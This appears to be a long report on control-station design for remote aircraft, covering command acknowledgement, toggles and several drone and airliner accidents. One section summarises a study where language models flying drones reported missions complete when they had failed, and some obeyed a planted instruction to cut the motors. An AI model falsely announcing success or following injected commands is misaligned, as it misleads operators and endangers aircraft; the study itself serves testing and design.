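An operator who sees no change after pressing a button will often press it again. Whether that is safe depends on what the button sends. For example, an operator might be supervising a cargo aircraft flying at 160 knots, or about 82 metres a second, through a link that takes 1.5 seconds each way. The operator presses a button to switch the autonomy off, sees no change after two seconds and presses it again. The table compares a toggle, which reverses whatever state the aircraft is in, with a button that sends "set autonomy off".

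| Seconds after first press | Distance flown | Toggle | "Set autonomy off" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 120 m | Autonomy goes off | Autonomy goes off |
| 2 | 160 m | Display still reads "on", so the operator presses again | Display still reads "on", so the operator presses again |
| 3 | 250 m | Display changes to "off" | Display changes to "off" |
| 3.5 | 290 m | Autonomy comes back on | Autonomy stays off |
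| 5 | 410 m | Display changes back to "on" | Display still reads "off" |

With the toggle, the display reads "off" for a second and a half while the autonomy is on. The operator has just seen the display change as hoped, and so has good reason to look away before it changes back. A jet at 400 knots would fly about a kilometre in those five seconds.

Other commands share this problem with toggles. Pressing "climb 1,000 feet" twice orders a climb of 2,000 feet, whereas "climb to 5,000 feet" gives the same result however many times the aircraft receives it. Programmers call the second kind of command idempotent. Emergency stops need this property most, because a person should press again when a stop doesn't work.

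Even an idempotent command can cause an error if it arrives late. If the operator sends "set autonomy off", changes their mind and sends "set autonomy on", a delayed copy of the first command may arrive last and undo the second. The Phoenix software attaches an identifier, a timestamp and a deadline to each control request, which lets software discard a command that is too old or out of order.

Delay also causes trouble when the operator moves the aircraft in small steps instead of giving it a target. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), which draws on very large amounts of remote operation of ground robots, reports that delay makes operators misjudge where the robot is. They overshoot, wait for the picture to catch up and then correct in reverse. The study attributes the delay to signal filtering, the robot's own movement and the video link, as well as the time the command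 takes to arrive, so a faster radio alone wouldn't eliminate it. A supervisor adjusting an aircraft's altitude with "up" and "down" keys over a slow link would probably have the same problem. Incremental entry, which did well in the laboratory, therefore has this drawback unless the keys change a number on the screen and the operator sends only the final value.

The simplest remedy is to tell the operator to wait. *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026), written for a control system outside aviation, calls for a visible response to every input within 0.2 seconds. If the equipment can't respond that quickly, it recommends warning users to expect a longer wait so that they don't repeat their inputs. An aircraft on a geostationary link can't respond within 0.2 seconds, but the control station can display "sent, waiting for aircraft" in that time.

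### How MAVLink acknowledges a command

MAVLink is a public protocol for messages between drones and their control stations. The two dominant open-source autopilots, ArduPilot and PX4, use it, according to *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026). MAVLink's *Command Protocol* describes how commands are exchanged as follows.

1. The station sends a message containing the command's number and up to seven parameters, such as a latitude or an altitude.
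2. The aircraft checks the command and quickly returns an acknowledgement with a result code.
3. If no acknowledgement arrives in time, the station sends the command again, raising a counter in one of the two message types to mark it as a repeat. After a set number of tries, it gives up.
4. If the command starts a long operation, the aircraft keeps sending acknowledgements marked "in progress", with a percentage if it has one. It then sends a final result.
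5. The station can ask the aircraft to cancel a long operation. An aircraft that doesn't support cancelling may simply carry on and keep reporting its progress.

| Reply | What it means | What the operator still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The command is valid and the autopilot will try to act on it | Whether the aircraft has started, or will finish |
| In progress | The aircraft is working on it | Whether it will finish |
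| Temporarily rejected | The aircraft is busy, for example with an earlier copy of the same command | When to try again |
| Denied, unsupported or failed | The aircraft won't do it or couldn't do it | Why, unless the reply includes a reason |
| Cancelled | The aircraft stopped a long operation on request | How far it had got |
| No reply | The command or the reply went missing | Which of the two went missing |

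According to the document, "accepted" doesn't mean completed, and most commands return only "accepted". The protocol's final reply to most commands therefore comes before the aircraft has done anything. A long operation that finishes successfully also ends with "accepted", so a display that simply prints the code will show the same word for an aircraft that is about to start and for one that has finished.

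If a station receives no reply to a climb command, either the command or the reply may have been lost. The aircraft may still be doing what it did before, or it may already be climbing. Because the operator can't tell which, resending is safe only for commands that do no harm when repeated.

The acknowledgement also doesn't fully identify the command it answers. MAVLink uses one command number for both arming a drone, which readies its motors to turn, and disarming it, with a parameter to say which. The reply contains the number but not the parameter, so it doesn't show whether the drone is answering a request to arm or to disarm, as a participant points out in a developers' discussion, *Question about handling command ACK ambiguity*. For a similar problem with flight modes, the discussion suggests ignoring the reply and reading the drone's regular status message. The repeat counter does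 not resolve the ambiguity either. In *What's the sense of confirmation field in COMMAND_LONG*, another developer asks how to tell which of several similar commands a station is resending when the drone has acknowledged only some of them.

A drone may accept an altitude but interpret it differently from what the operator intended. Only one of MAVLink's two message types specifies what the altitude is measured from; the document describes the reference in the other as "arbitrary". An operator could send an altitude of 500 metres above sea level and get "accepted" from a drone that interprets it as 500 metres above the launch point.

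### What the protocol leaves to the display designer

MAVLink defines the messages sent over the radio, but whoever writes the control station's software decides what the operator sees. QGroundControl, a widely used free program, illustrates how many decisions this involves.

QGroundControl's programmers chose not to follow the rule about resending. They give their reason in a comment in *MavCommandQueue.cc*, the file that handles commands. On a noisy link, an order to arm might fail twice and get through on the third try, six seconds later, when the user has walked up to the drone to see what is wrong. The program therefore sends most commands once. It repeats only a few, such as requests for information when it first connects, and *MavCommandQueue.h* limits those to three tries. Sending once is the better rule for a command that can spin a propeller, but it is harder to defend for "hold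 position", since losing that command might hurt somebody and receiving it late rarely does.

The program also sends nothing if the operator presses again while a command is waiting for its reply. Instead, it shows a message that it is waiting for the previous response to the same command. This would prevent the toggle accident in the table above. But the check compares only the command's number and the part of the aircraft it is going to. Arming and disarming share a number, so an operator who arms a drone by mistake and immediately presses "disarm" would get the same message and could not send the command until the drone replied or the wait timed out.

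That wait is 120 seconds on links the user has marked as high-latency. A cargo aircraft at 160 knots flies almost 10 kilometres in that time. A long wait makes sense for a satellite service that holds messages back, but the operator needs to see throughout that the command is still unanswered.

QGroundControl shows a message when the aircraft denies a command, rejects it temporarily, doesn't support it or fails to carry it out, and another when the aircraft doesn't respond. When the aircraft accepts a command, the standard routine shows nothing. The operator is meant to see the result elsewhere on the screen, such as in the flight mode or the altitude. This reduces the number of messages, but the absence of a message can mean either that the aircraft has accepted the command or that it hasn't answered yet. A small label beside the altitude box, changing from "sent" to "accepted" to "climbing,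 3,400 ft", would show the difference without interrupting the operator.

### Emirates flight 521

The best-documented accident involving a button that did nothing happened to a crewed airliner. On 3 August 2016, Emirates flight 521, a Boeing 777 with 300 people aboard, tried to land at Dubai in shifting winds. It floated a long way down the runway, and the captain decided to go around, which means abandoning the landing to try again. He pressed the go-around switch on the thrust levers, which normally makes the autothrottle push the levers forward to increase thrust. The switch had no effect, and 18 seconds later the aircraft hit the runway. Everybody aboard escaped, but an explosion in the fire that followed killed a firefighter.

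The Air Accident Investigation Sector's *Runway Impact during Attempted Go-Around* (2020), the official report from the United Arab Emirates, explains why the switch had no effect. The 777 disables its go-around switches when it is less than two feet above the ground and either senses weight on a main wheel or has been that low for more than three seconds. The right wheels had touched the runway about two and a half seconds before the captain pressed the switch. Neither pilot noticed the touchdown, and no light, message or sound alerted them that the aircraft had disabled the switches.

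Several things then looked or sounded like success. The cockpit recorder picked up a click, most likely from the switch, which confirmed only that the captain had pressed it. He raised the nose, and the aircraft still had enough speed to lift off with its engines idling. It reached 35 feet in two seconds, about as quickly as on a normal take-off. The co-pilot checked the rate of climb and correctly called "Positive climb". The crew raised the landing gear and answered a call from the control tower as the aircraft lost speed. It climbed no higher than 85 feet.

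The only signs that the command had failed were indications that didn't change. The main flight display still showed the autothrottle mode as "IDLE" when it should have changed to "THR", for thrust. The engine gauge readings stayed low. The levers didn't move, although the captain said he had kept his hand on them throughout. He later described himself as "tunnel visioned".

A second press would have worked, because the switches work again above two feet. Boeing calculated that full thrust as late as 58 feet, when the crew raised the gear, would have saved the aircraft with at least 17 feet to spare. The captain pressed the switch again and pushed the thrust levers forward by hand only three seconds before impact. The engines need about six seconds to go from idle to go-around thrust when the levers are pushed by hand, and eight when the autothrottle moves them.

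The investigators listed the pilots' failure to monitor their instruments and check the thrust among the causes of the accident, and the missing alerts among the contributing factors. That ranking is debatable, because two qualified pilots overlooked the same unchanged word, and the display deserves much of the blame for that. The captain had practised 54 go-arounds in the simulator, but the normal ones had all begun above 50 feet, where the switch works. The manuals didn't fully explain the conditions in which it doesn't work. The Air Accident Investigation Sector did ask the US regulator to study the switch logic with Boeing, and asked Boeing to add an alert for a go-around without enough thrust.

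The same switches have also produced a command that nobody gave. The FAA received reports of 777s whose thrust levers advanced by themselves on the ground, probably because a short circuit made the aircraft sense a press. The aircraft can therefore wrongly register even "pressed", the simplest of the six events. Pushing the levers by hand is not a perfect fallback either. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2024) responded in part to a case in which the autothrottle failed to disconnect after a pilot pushed the levers by hand, and the aircraft became too slow. According to FlightGlobal, a software update had accidentally introduced that fault.

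### Failed drone flights announced as successes

In a 2026 experiment, Ramos Silva and Burke measured how often a misleading status message fools the operator, using a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, in place of a human. They built a server that lets such models fly drones by calling functions such as "take off" or "fly to this point". They scored 1,037 flights, 27 with small real quadcopters in netted cages and the rest in simulation. To judge whether a mission had succeeded, they used flight records rather than the model's account.

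Of the 1,037 flights, 124 failed. In 62 of those failures, the model reported that the mission was complete. One of these reports also gave the drone's position, 1,209 metres from the launch point. The researchers read all 62 transcripts and sorted them by the information the server had sent the model.

- In 5, the server had wrongly reported the mission as complete.
- In 23, the server had sent a true message that read like completion.
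- In 34, nothing from the server supported the claim.

The 23 cases are the closest match to an ambiguous button light. Most often, a movement function returned "success" as soon as the autopilot accepted the command, before the drone had moved, and the model treated this as confirmation that the drone had arrived. The same confusion contributed to the largest class of failures, 20 flights in which the model sent its next command without checking where the drone was.

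Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that the component that holds the state of the mission must be the one that reports whether the mission is done. In their system, the function that passed on a movement command received only the autopilot's acceptance, while the autopilot tracked the drone's position. An accurate reply from the function would have been "accepted, 60 metres to go", with "arrived" sent only once the position reported by the autopilot matched the target. By the same rule, a control station's "completed" light for a climb should depend on the aircraft's measured altitude, and flight 521 would have had an indicator driven by engine thrust.

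The server's mission software broke this rule in another way. In 13 flights with the PX4 autopilot, it accepted a flight plan and reported that the mission had started, but the aircraft never flew the plan. A status of "being carried out" therefore needs evidence from the aircraft, just as "completed" does. The researchers also recommend putting the time on every status reply, so that an operator on a slow link can see, for example, that "autonomy: off" is three seconds old.

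Better messages would have prevented fewer than half of the 62 false announcements, because unclear messages did not explain the other 34. People may do better than the models did, since a person can look at a map and see that the drone hasn't moved. But a supervisor with several aircraft and a radio to answer may read "success" and move on. The failure count is probably too low, because the researchers reflew some failed missions after fixing faults in their server and counted the new results instead.

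Clear refusals seem to have worked much better than vague success messages. The server's refusals named the rule that the command had broken and suggested a remedy. Ten of 12 routine missions on ArduPilot and 12 of 15 on PX4 still succeeded after the server refused at least one command. The samples are small, and nobody tested a vaguer refusal for comparison.

The server also sent an "are you sure?" prompt before running dangerous commands, and required the model to send back a one-time code. When the researchers planted a malicious instruction to cut the motors, the models that kept following it returned the code and cut them. The prompt went to the same model that had made the error, over the same channel. The researchers suggest a button for a human operator instead, but they haven't built it.

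### Making feedback noticeable

A correct message doesn't help an operator who doesn't notice it. The crew of Flight 521 had accurate feedback in several forms and missed all of it. This accident shows how each kind of feedback can fail, but a single case can't show how often people miss each one.

People see little outside the spot they are looking at, so feedback about a command should appear where the operator will be looking just after giving it. The unchanged "IDLE" was at the top of the main flight display, where pilots are trained to look, but both pilots had been looking out at the runway, following their manual's instructions for landing. They had also missed a 12-knot rise in airspeed a few seconds earlier. For a supervisor at a desk, the right place is usually beside the button or the number. A fighter pilot who directs a drone from a tablet will look back outside at once, so the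 tablet is the wrong place for the message.

Change attracts attention, but a failed command often changes nothing on the screen. A mode that should have switched from "IDLE" to "THR" and didn't is therefore much harder to spot than one that switched when it shouldn't have. Designers can help by making the wait visible. If the label changes to "waiting" when the operator presses the button, and to an amber "no reply" after a few seconds, the screen changes even when the command is lost.

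Sound reaches people who are looking elsewhere, but it competes with other sounds. Just after the captain of flight 521 called "Go-around", an automatic voice twice announced "long landing", which was accurate but concerned a landing he had already abandoned. The relevant warnings, "don't sink" and a low-airspeed alert, came in about the last three seconds, when he was already pushing the levers forward.

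Remote operators mostly lack feedback through touch. The 777's autothrottle moves the thrust levers, so a pilot with a hand on them can feel it working. The captain had his hand on the levers but didn't register that they were still. People seem to notice a movement more easily than its absence, by touch as well as by sight. A control station could have a lever that moves or a button that vibrates to confirm a command, but this feedback would help most if a separate movement signalled failure.

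Feedback may work better if the operator has to respond to it than if it is only displayed. The advantage of incremental entry over the keypad in the laboratory is only indirect evidence for this, because the experiment tested number entry, not replies from aircraft.

Boeing argued, and the investigators agreed, that any alert close to touchdown distracts the crew and may lead to errors. For the same reason, the 777 suppresses its forward-looking windshear warnings below 50 feet. This makes a go-around alert hard to design, because the crew most needs it close to the period when alerts do the most harm. The investigators proposed an alert that would sound only when the crew has commanded a go-around and the thrust is too low. This partly avoids the problem, because the alert would not sound in ordinary landings.

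Most people would soon start to ignore an alarm that is usually false. Suppose a supervisor's station sends 1,000 commands. The link loses 5 of them, and another 30 get a reply that takes longer than three seconds. If the station sounds an alarm after three seconds without a reply, the supervisor hears 35 alarms, and only one in seven is about a lost command. Waiting ten seconds might remove nearly all the false alarms, but an aircraft at 160 knots would fly about 800 metres before the supervisor learned that a command had gone missing. The delay should depend on the command, and be much shorter for an order to stop or turn away than for a change of camera angle.

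The ACORN guide calls for feedback messages in a consistent style and format. This helps people learn a system, but it can also work against them, because a warning that looks like a routine prompt is easy to dismiss. That probably happened on the AirAsia X flight from Sydney. Messages about ordinary progress can share a quiet format, while a refusal or a lost command needs to look different. QGroundControl makes refusals the most distinct by putting them in a box that the operator has to deal with before doing anything else. The box is hard to miss, but in a busy minute it also covers the controls with a message about a command that may no longer matter.

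## Controls whose effect depends on the mode, the console or the selected aircraft

A supervisor can enter the right altitude, receive an accurate acknowledgement and still cause harm, because the same control can do different things at different times. In the A320 cockpit, for example, the same window displayed both rates and angles. Control stations are more prone to this problem because software can change what a lever or key does without changing how it looks. US crews have crashed aircraft in each of the ways described in this section.

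| What the operator does | Effect in one state | Effect in another state |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves a lever in its middle position | Locks the camera's iris, if the console is running the camera | Shuts off the engine's fuel, if the console is flying the aircraft |
| Pushes a stick left while watching the aircraft from the runway | The aircraft moves to the operator's left, if it is flying away | The aircraft moves to the operator's right, if it is approaching |
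| Sends "stop engine" | Stops the wrecked aircraft the crew has in mind | Stops a flying aircraft that the station has since taken over |

Practice can make such errors more likely. Someone who has made a movement hundreds of times no longer plans it. A familiar cue triggers it, leaving their attention free. Norman makes this point about slips in general in his book on everyday design, and says they are more common among skilled people than beginners. He uses the term "capture slip" for a more familiar action replacing the intended one, and "description-similarity slip" for acting on something that resembles the right target. A control with two meanings makes capture slips more likely because the habit is tied to the movement, which feels the same in both states.

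### Nogales, 25 April 2006

The Predator B is a drone with a 66-foot wingspan, made by General Atomics and flown by the US Air Force as the MQ-9 Reaper. In 2006 US Customs and Border Protection was using one to patrol the Mexican border from a control station at Sierra Vista, Arizona. The station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot normally flew from one while a Border Patrol agent worked the camera from the other.

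The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Brief of Accident* (2007) describes a "condition lever" that had different functions on the pilot's console and the camera console. On the pilot's console, pushing the lever forward opened the engine's fuel valve, moving it to the middle closed the valve, and pulling it back feathered the propeller (turned the blades edge-on to the wind to reduce drag). On the camera console, pushing it forward widened the iris, moving it to the middle locked the iris, and pulling it back narrowed it. Camera operators usually left the lever in the middle, which would stop the engine if that console took over flying the aircraft.

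Before take-off, the pilot's console couldn't connect to the aircraft, so a technician, on the manufacturer's advice, swapped the main processor cards between the two consoles. Both then connected, and the aircraft left almost two hours late. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to the border agency, warned that such a swap may move an unresolved fault to the backup console. A log in the station recorded 16 lock-ups (frozen console screens) since 12 December 2005.

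The accident pilot began his second turn at the controls at 03:00. Soon afterwards the lower screen on his console went blank, and when the picture came back, the data on it had frozen. He decided to move to the camera console, and the Border Patrol agent got up and left the station. The pilot said he checked that the ignition and the stability system were on, which are the first two items on the checklist for switching consoles. He did not do the third, which is to match the lever that controls fuel and feathering. He told investigators that he was in a hurry and had not used the checklist.

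| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 03:32:57 | Control passes to the camera console |
| 03:32:58 | The recorded lever position is "stop", which closes the fuel valve |
| 03:33:01 | An engine-out warning appears on the console's lower display |
| 03:33:15 | The station loses the camera picture |
| 03:33:48 | A speed warning appears, and the aircraft pitches up, then down |
| 03:34:11 | The aircraft starts a left turn |
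| 03:35:03 | The station loses all data and video from the aircraft |
| 03:39:45 | An air traffic controller tells the pilot that radar contact is lost |
| 03:40 | The pilot reports that the link to the aircraft has failed |
| About 03:50 | The aircraft hits a hillside north-west of Nogales |

For two minutes, from 03:33:01 to 03:35:03, the crew had a live link to the aircraft and an on-screen warning that its engine had stopped. The NTSB found from the recorded data that the second console had not locked up, and that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly. The engine normally restarted automatically if the lever was in the forward third of its range.

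On the pilot's console, engine readings appeared on the main screen and turned red when they fell too low. The camera console didn't normally show these readings because camera operators didn't need them, and the pilot said they were missing after the switch. The warning was on a lower screen, among several other highlighted warnings that weren't ordered by importance. An alarm also sounded, but the station used the same tone for every fault. The technician heard it and thought the aircraft had lost its backup satellite link. The aircraft did shut that link down to save its battery after the engine stopped, so he may have noticed a real effect of the engine failure without recognising the cause.

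The pilot noticed that the aircraft wasn't holding its altitude but did not know why. According to the technician, the pilot said that the second console had locked up too. This was a natural conclusion, since he had just watched the first console freeze and the second one's main screen was blank. The crew therefore switched off the ground equipment that carried the radio link, intending to trigger the lost-link procedure, in which the aircraft flies a stored route by itself until somebody regains contact. The pilot expected it to climb to 15,000 feet.

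With its engine stopped, the aircraft could only glide, and it soon sank out of radio range. Switching off the link had also removed the crew's means of restarting the engine. The backup satellite link was down, and the aircraft's automatic ignition did not work without that backup link.

Even if the engine had been running, the aircraft would probably not have climbed as the pilot expected. Another pilot had entered an initial lost-link altitude of 9,000 feet while setting up the mission, and nobody had increased it when the aircraft moved to an area that needed a higher one. The wreck lay within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was hurt.

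The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist when switching consoles and the absence of a flight instructor, without whom this pilot was not allowed to fly the aircraft. It listed the unresolved lock-ups, the manufacturer's inadequate maintenance procedures and the agency's weak oversight as associated factors. It did not list the lever, but the letter, dated a week before the board adopted its report, said that giving one lever two functions can cause an unsafe condition if people don't follow the procedures.

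The letter asked the agency to require General Atomics to modify the system to prevent inadvertent engine shutdowns. It also asked for distinct visual and audible warnings of engine failures and lock-ups, ranked by urgency; a fix for the lock-ups; and a second pilot or an equally effective backup during flights. A design change had already been proposed to block transfers between consoles while their levers were in different positions. The investigators had requested details of this change but could not assess it because neither the agency nor General Atomics had released them.

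In November 2006 another of the agency's Predator Bs had a lock-up. While it was landing, a fault in the camera interface changed the pilot's view, and the pilot steered the aircraft off the side of the runway.

### The same lever in the Seychelles and at Syracuse

In two crashes after the one at Nogales, pilots of the same type of aircraft reached for the flap lever and moved the condition lever instead, whereas nobody at Nogales had moved the lever to the wrong place. Norman calls this kind of error a description-similarity slip, and it can happen even when each lever has only one function.

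On 4 April 2012, an MQ-9 operated by contractors for the US Air Force took off from the Seychelles. The pilot forgot to raise the flaps and then switched on the automatic speed control, which set off a "Flaps Override" warning. The sensor operator, who runs the camera, read the warning out. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, the pilot pulled the condition lever back to "stop" four seconds later. The lever has a detent, a notch the hand can feel, about a third of the way back, and it made a sound that the cockpit recording picked up, but he kept pulling. The flap lever stayed at its take-off setting for the whole flight.

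The sensor operator noticed the engine failure eight seconds after the pilot had caused it, and the crew started the engine-failure checklist. Its third item is to move the condition lever back "as required". The pilot pulled it all the way back, which feathered the propeller. Feathering lengthens the glide, so it is sensible when an engine has broken down. This engine was healthy and had stopped only because the lever had cut off its fuel. The checklist assumes that the engine has failed, and by following it the pilot moved the lever further from the only position that could have allowed a restart. The flight data show no attempt to restart the engine.

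The pilot then made a second error, leaving the wheels up for the landing. Lowering them took two actions, moving a handle and pulling a trigger on the control stick. He moved the handle and said that the gear was coming down, but he never pulled the trigger. His display showed the message "Ready To Lower Landing Gear" until the aircraft crashed. The aircraft hit the runway, bounced, skidded, rose again and came down in the sea, 4 minutes and 15 seconds after take-off. The board's simulation indicated that it could have landed successfully with its wheels down.

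The board named the lever movement and the unfinished gear sequence as causes, and the pilot's limited recent experience of launches, only one in the previous 60 days, as a substantial contributor. This counts against any simple claim that practice causes slips. The Nogales accident doesn't clearly support that claim either. Its pilot had 519 hours on the older Predator A, whose console has no condition lever to match, and only 27 on the Predator B. Habits from the older aircraft may have led him to switch consoles without thinking about fuel, but so may inexperience with the new one. The evidence fits a narrower claim, that practice is dangerous when it comes from a different control layout and the pilot has had little recent practice on the current one.

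The Syracuse crash was faster than the Seychelles one and left no time to recover. On 25 June 2020, a New York Air National Guard crew launched an MQ-9 on a training flight. It lost all engine power about seven seconds after leaving the ground and crashed 21 seconds later. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pilot Mixed Up MQ-9 Controls in June 2020 Crash*, the accident board found that the pilot had pulled the condition lever backwards instead of pushing the flap lever forward to reduce the flaps. Stars and Stripes' *Gone in 65 seconds* puts the crash about a minute after take-off, presumably counting from the start of the take-off run. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was about $6.1 million.

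In this situation, one lever has to be moved forward and the other back, so the pilot carried out the complete action for the wrong lever rather than just knocking it by accident. A difference in direction is therefore weak protection on its own, as the detent was in the Seychelles.

The time available to recover matters as much as the slip itself. If the Syracuse crew had needed eight seconds to notice the failure, as the Seychelles crew did, they would have had 13 seconds left to work out the cause, move the lever and wait for the engine to recover. Better warnings might have saved the aircraft at Nogales, where the crew had two minutes of contact with it and plenty of height. Just after take-off, only a control that prevents the slip is likely to help.

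### What older accident reviews counted

Kevin Williams, a researcher at the US Federal Aviation Administration, had described several accidents of this kind before the Nogales crash. *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004) covers 74 Army, 239 Navy and 15 Air Force accidents from 1986 to 2004. The aircraft and control stations involved have since changed or gone out of service.

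| Aircraft | Accidents | Involving human factors | Largest human-factors group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter (Army) | 32 | 15 (47%) | Landing by a pilot beside the runway, 7 |
| Shadow (Army) | 24 | 5 (21%) | None; four categories had 2 each |
| Pioneer (Navy) | 239 | 68 (28%) | Landing by a pilot beside the runway, 46 |
| Predator (Air Force) | 12 | 8 (67%) | Procedural error, 6 |
| Global Hawk (Air Force) | 3 | 1 (33%) | The taxi speed of 155 knots |

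These percentages are uncertain because many of the records were one-sentence summaries, the Army had until recently investigated drone crashes the same way as vehicle accidents, and Williams sorted the cases partly by his own judgement. The Air Force supplied only its most serious accidents, which may be why the Predator's share looks so high.

Other counts from the same years differ even more. Aviation Today's *Learning from UAV Mishaps* (2005) cites a Defense Department study that attributed 17% of mishaps to human error, and an Air Force study that found human factors in 133 of 221 accidents (60.2%) between 1994 and 2003. "Human error" usually means something a crew member did, whereas "human factors" can include a bad display or a poor training plan, so the second label covers far more accidents.

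The individual cases are more useful than the percentages. Newer totals would not settle the question unless investigators recorded which control the operator touched and what it was set to do at that moment. *Human Factors of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, an exploratory NASA study of incident reports, describes a lack of incident data on the human factors of uncrewed aircraft.

The largest group of accidents in Williams's data involves a control whose effect changes with the aircraft's direction. Hunter and Pioneer pilots landed the aircraft from beside the runway, steering with a hand-held box like those used for model aircraft. Pushing the stick left moves the aircraft to the pilot's left as it flies away, but to the pilot's right as it flies back to land. These landings account for 53 of the 97 human-factors accidents in the table. Williams attributes at least part of the difficulty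 to this reversal, though landing by eye from the ground is hard for other reasons too.

In his 2006 review, Williams describes three experimental interfaces meant to remove the reversal. A hand-held model of the aircraft, which the pilot tilted to steer, gave the fastest response but kept the reversal. A screen view from behind the aircraft removed it, but the pilot had to keep refocusing between screen and sky. Voice commands removed it if they gave directions relative to the world, such as "go north", but they were slower and less reliable. The military mostly avoided the problem by automating landings or moving the pilot indoors.

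Indoors, the trouble came from menus and keys, which left some destructive commands within easy reach. On the Predator, the sequence of function keys that controlled the lights was almost the same as the one that cut off the engine. Another Predator pilot accidentally ran a program that erased the aircraft's onboard memory in flight, and Williams found it notable that the software allowed this. Yet the harmless command to switch off the autopilot took about seven seconds, because the pilot had to go through four menus.

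Handing an aircraft from one station or pilot to another caused accidents in almost every system Williams looked at. A Hunter crashed after the pilot who took it over did not notice that somebody had left the autopilot disabled. During another Hunter handover, the new pilot skipped some checks and missed a switch in the wrong position. A Predator crew did the handover steps out of order, turned off both the engine and the stability system, and lost the aircraft in a dive.

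In July 2004, 21 months before the Nogales accident, an Altair, a close relative of the Predator B, had a similar engine failure. One console failed, the crew switched to the other, and the engine stopped because a fuel control there was in the wrong position. The Altair avoided a crash because the pilot used the checklist to restart the engine, then climbed back to altitude. Williams described the incident in his 2004 review.

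In his 2006 review, published in the month of the Nogales crash, he recommended displays that show every critical setting to the person taking over, and a link between the two stations that matches the new station's settings to the old one's before control passes. The link would have kept the engine running at Nogales. However, a console that has locked up may be unable to report its settings, so the aircraft's own report of whether its fuel valve is open would be a better reference.

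### Commands to the wrong aircraft

When one person supervises several aircraft, selecting a different aircraft works like changing modes. Every button and number field looks the same but now applies to the newly selected aircraft.

The clearest real case involved two of the Army's Shadow aircraft. One was damaged when its automatic landing system failed, and the crew at the control station sent it a command to stop its engine. The command never arrived because the accident had broken the antenna, and the station's software kept waiting for an acknowledgement. When the crew then took control of the second Shadow, which was coming in to land, the station sent it the pending command. Its engine stopped and it crashed.

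Williams classed the accident as both a procedural error, because the crew had skipped checklist items before taking over the second aircraft, and a display problem, because nothing clearly showed that the command was still pending. The command itself was also flawed, because it stayed attached to the station's current link instead of to one aircraft. An aircraft identifier and an expiry time, like the deadlines in the Phoenix software, would have made it harmless.

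A supervisor can make the same error without any leftover command. Suppose one person supervises two cargo aircraft, Cargo 1 at 3,000 feet and Cargo 2 at 7,000. A controller tells Cargo 1 to climb to 5,000 feet. The supervisor, who has just checked the fuel on Cargo 2 and still has it selected, types 5000 and presses "send". Cargo 2 starts to descend, perhaps through the path of other traffic, and Cargo 1 stays at 3,000 feet.

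Most of the defences against wrong numbers and lost commands do not catch a command sent to the wrong aircraft. The altitude is the one the controller gave, in the right unit, and is safe for either type of aircraft. The acknowledgement is genuine, but if the display shows only "accepted", the supervisor is led to believe that the intended aircraft accepted the command. If the display showed the change, as in "Cargo 2: descend 2,000 ft", the supervisor would probably notice the error. But "turn left 30 degrees" looks the same for both aircraft, so the supervisor would notice the error only by reading the name.

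Adding aircraft increases the opportunities for this slip. If each aircraft is equally likely to need the next command, the supervisor has to change the selection for half of all commands with two aircraft, three-quarters with four and nine-tenths with ten. If each aircraft needs ten commands in a flight, that makes about 10 changes with two aircraft, 30 with four and 90 with ten. Supervisors often give one aircraft several commands in a row, so the real numbers are lower, but they still grow faster than the number of aircraft.

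Software can increase the risk of error by changing which aircraft is selected. For example, a station might automatically select any aircraft that raises an alarm. That saves time when the supervisor is idle. But if the supervisor is halfway through typing an altitude for another aircraft, the rest of the entry and the "send" command may go to the one with the alarm. A safer design would show the alarm but let only the supervisor change the selection.

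A station could also remove the selection step by giving each aircraft its own panel and altitude field, so that where the supervisor types determines which aircraft gets the command. This works for two or three aircraft on a wide desk, but it is harder with ten, and harder still on a tablet in a fighter cockpit, like the one an F-22 pilot used to direct a drone in 2025. On a small screen, the "send" button could include the aircraft's name, as in "Send to Cargo 2". However, a pilot could easily stop reading the name after a hundred presses, and similar call signs would make the label even less effective.

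### Pilot error or design-induced error

News reports of both the Nogales and the Syracuse crashes centred on the pilot's action. Stars and Stripes put "pilot error" in its Syracuse headline, and FlightGlobal reported that the Nogales pilot failed to match the controls. These accounts are accurate but incomplete. The opposing explanation is that the controls made the error likely and that another pilot would eventually have made it. This explanation points towards changing the controls, rather than towards the training and discipline that blaming the pilot suggests.

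There is a real case against the Nogales pilot. The checklist at the console included a step to match the lever, and following it would have kept the engine running. The Altair pilot had shown that even a stopped engine was recoverable. When the Nogales instructor finally walked in, he looked at the controls and said they were in the wrong position, so a properly trained person could see the problem.

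Even if this was pilot error, several organisations had let the pilot fly without proper training for the situation. His training records include nothing on switching between consoles, and he had not completed five training events, including handover procedures on the ground and in the air. He could not rehearse the emergency in a simulator because none existed for the Predator B. A verbal approval let him fly only with an instructor in the station, but the instructor was in a building across the ramp.

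In *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, Carrigan, Long and colleagues identify mode confusion over the lever as the most immediate cause of the crash. They argue that a warning and a lockout, triggered by any attempt to transfer control with unmatched levers, could have prevented it, and that designers should plan for operator mistakes. They also criticise the NTSB for leaving underlying causes unaddressed. This criticism is fair when applied to the board's statement of probable cause, which omits the lever, but less fair when applied to its letter, which asked for changes to the shutdown hazard, the warnings, the restart system and the power supply.

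The best evidence for the design account is that different crews repeated the error. Between 2004 and 2020, at least four crews working for different organisations shut down a healthy engine through the fuel control on this family of aircraft, two by switching consoles and two by moving the wrong lever. One pilot's carelessness cannot explain that pattern. We don't have the number of flights on which pilots used the levers correctly, but it must be very large, so the slip is probably rare. Training can reduce these slips but not eliminate them, and each one may destroy an aircraft.

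The design of the controls explains the Nogales crash better than the Syracuse crash. At Nogales the lever was where a camera operator should have left it, but that setting caused the crash when control moved to the other console. The proposal to block transfers between unmatched levers suggests that engineers thought the software could detect the conflict. At Syracuse the pilot moved the condition lever, which was working as it always does in flight, so a transfer lock would have made no difference. The case against the design at Syracuse rests on the earlier Seychelles crash, which had already shown that a pilot could confuse these two levers and that the detent would not stop the movement.

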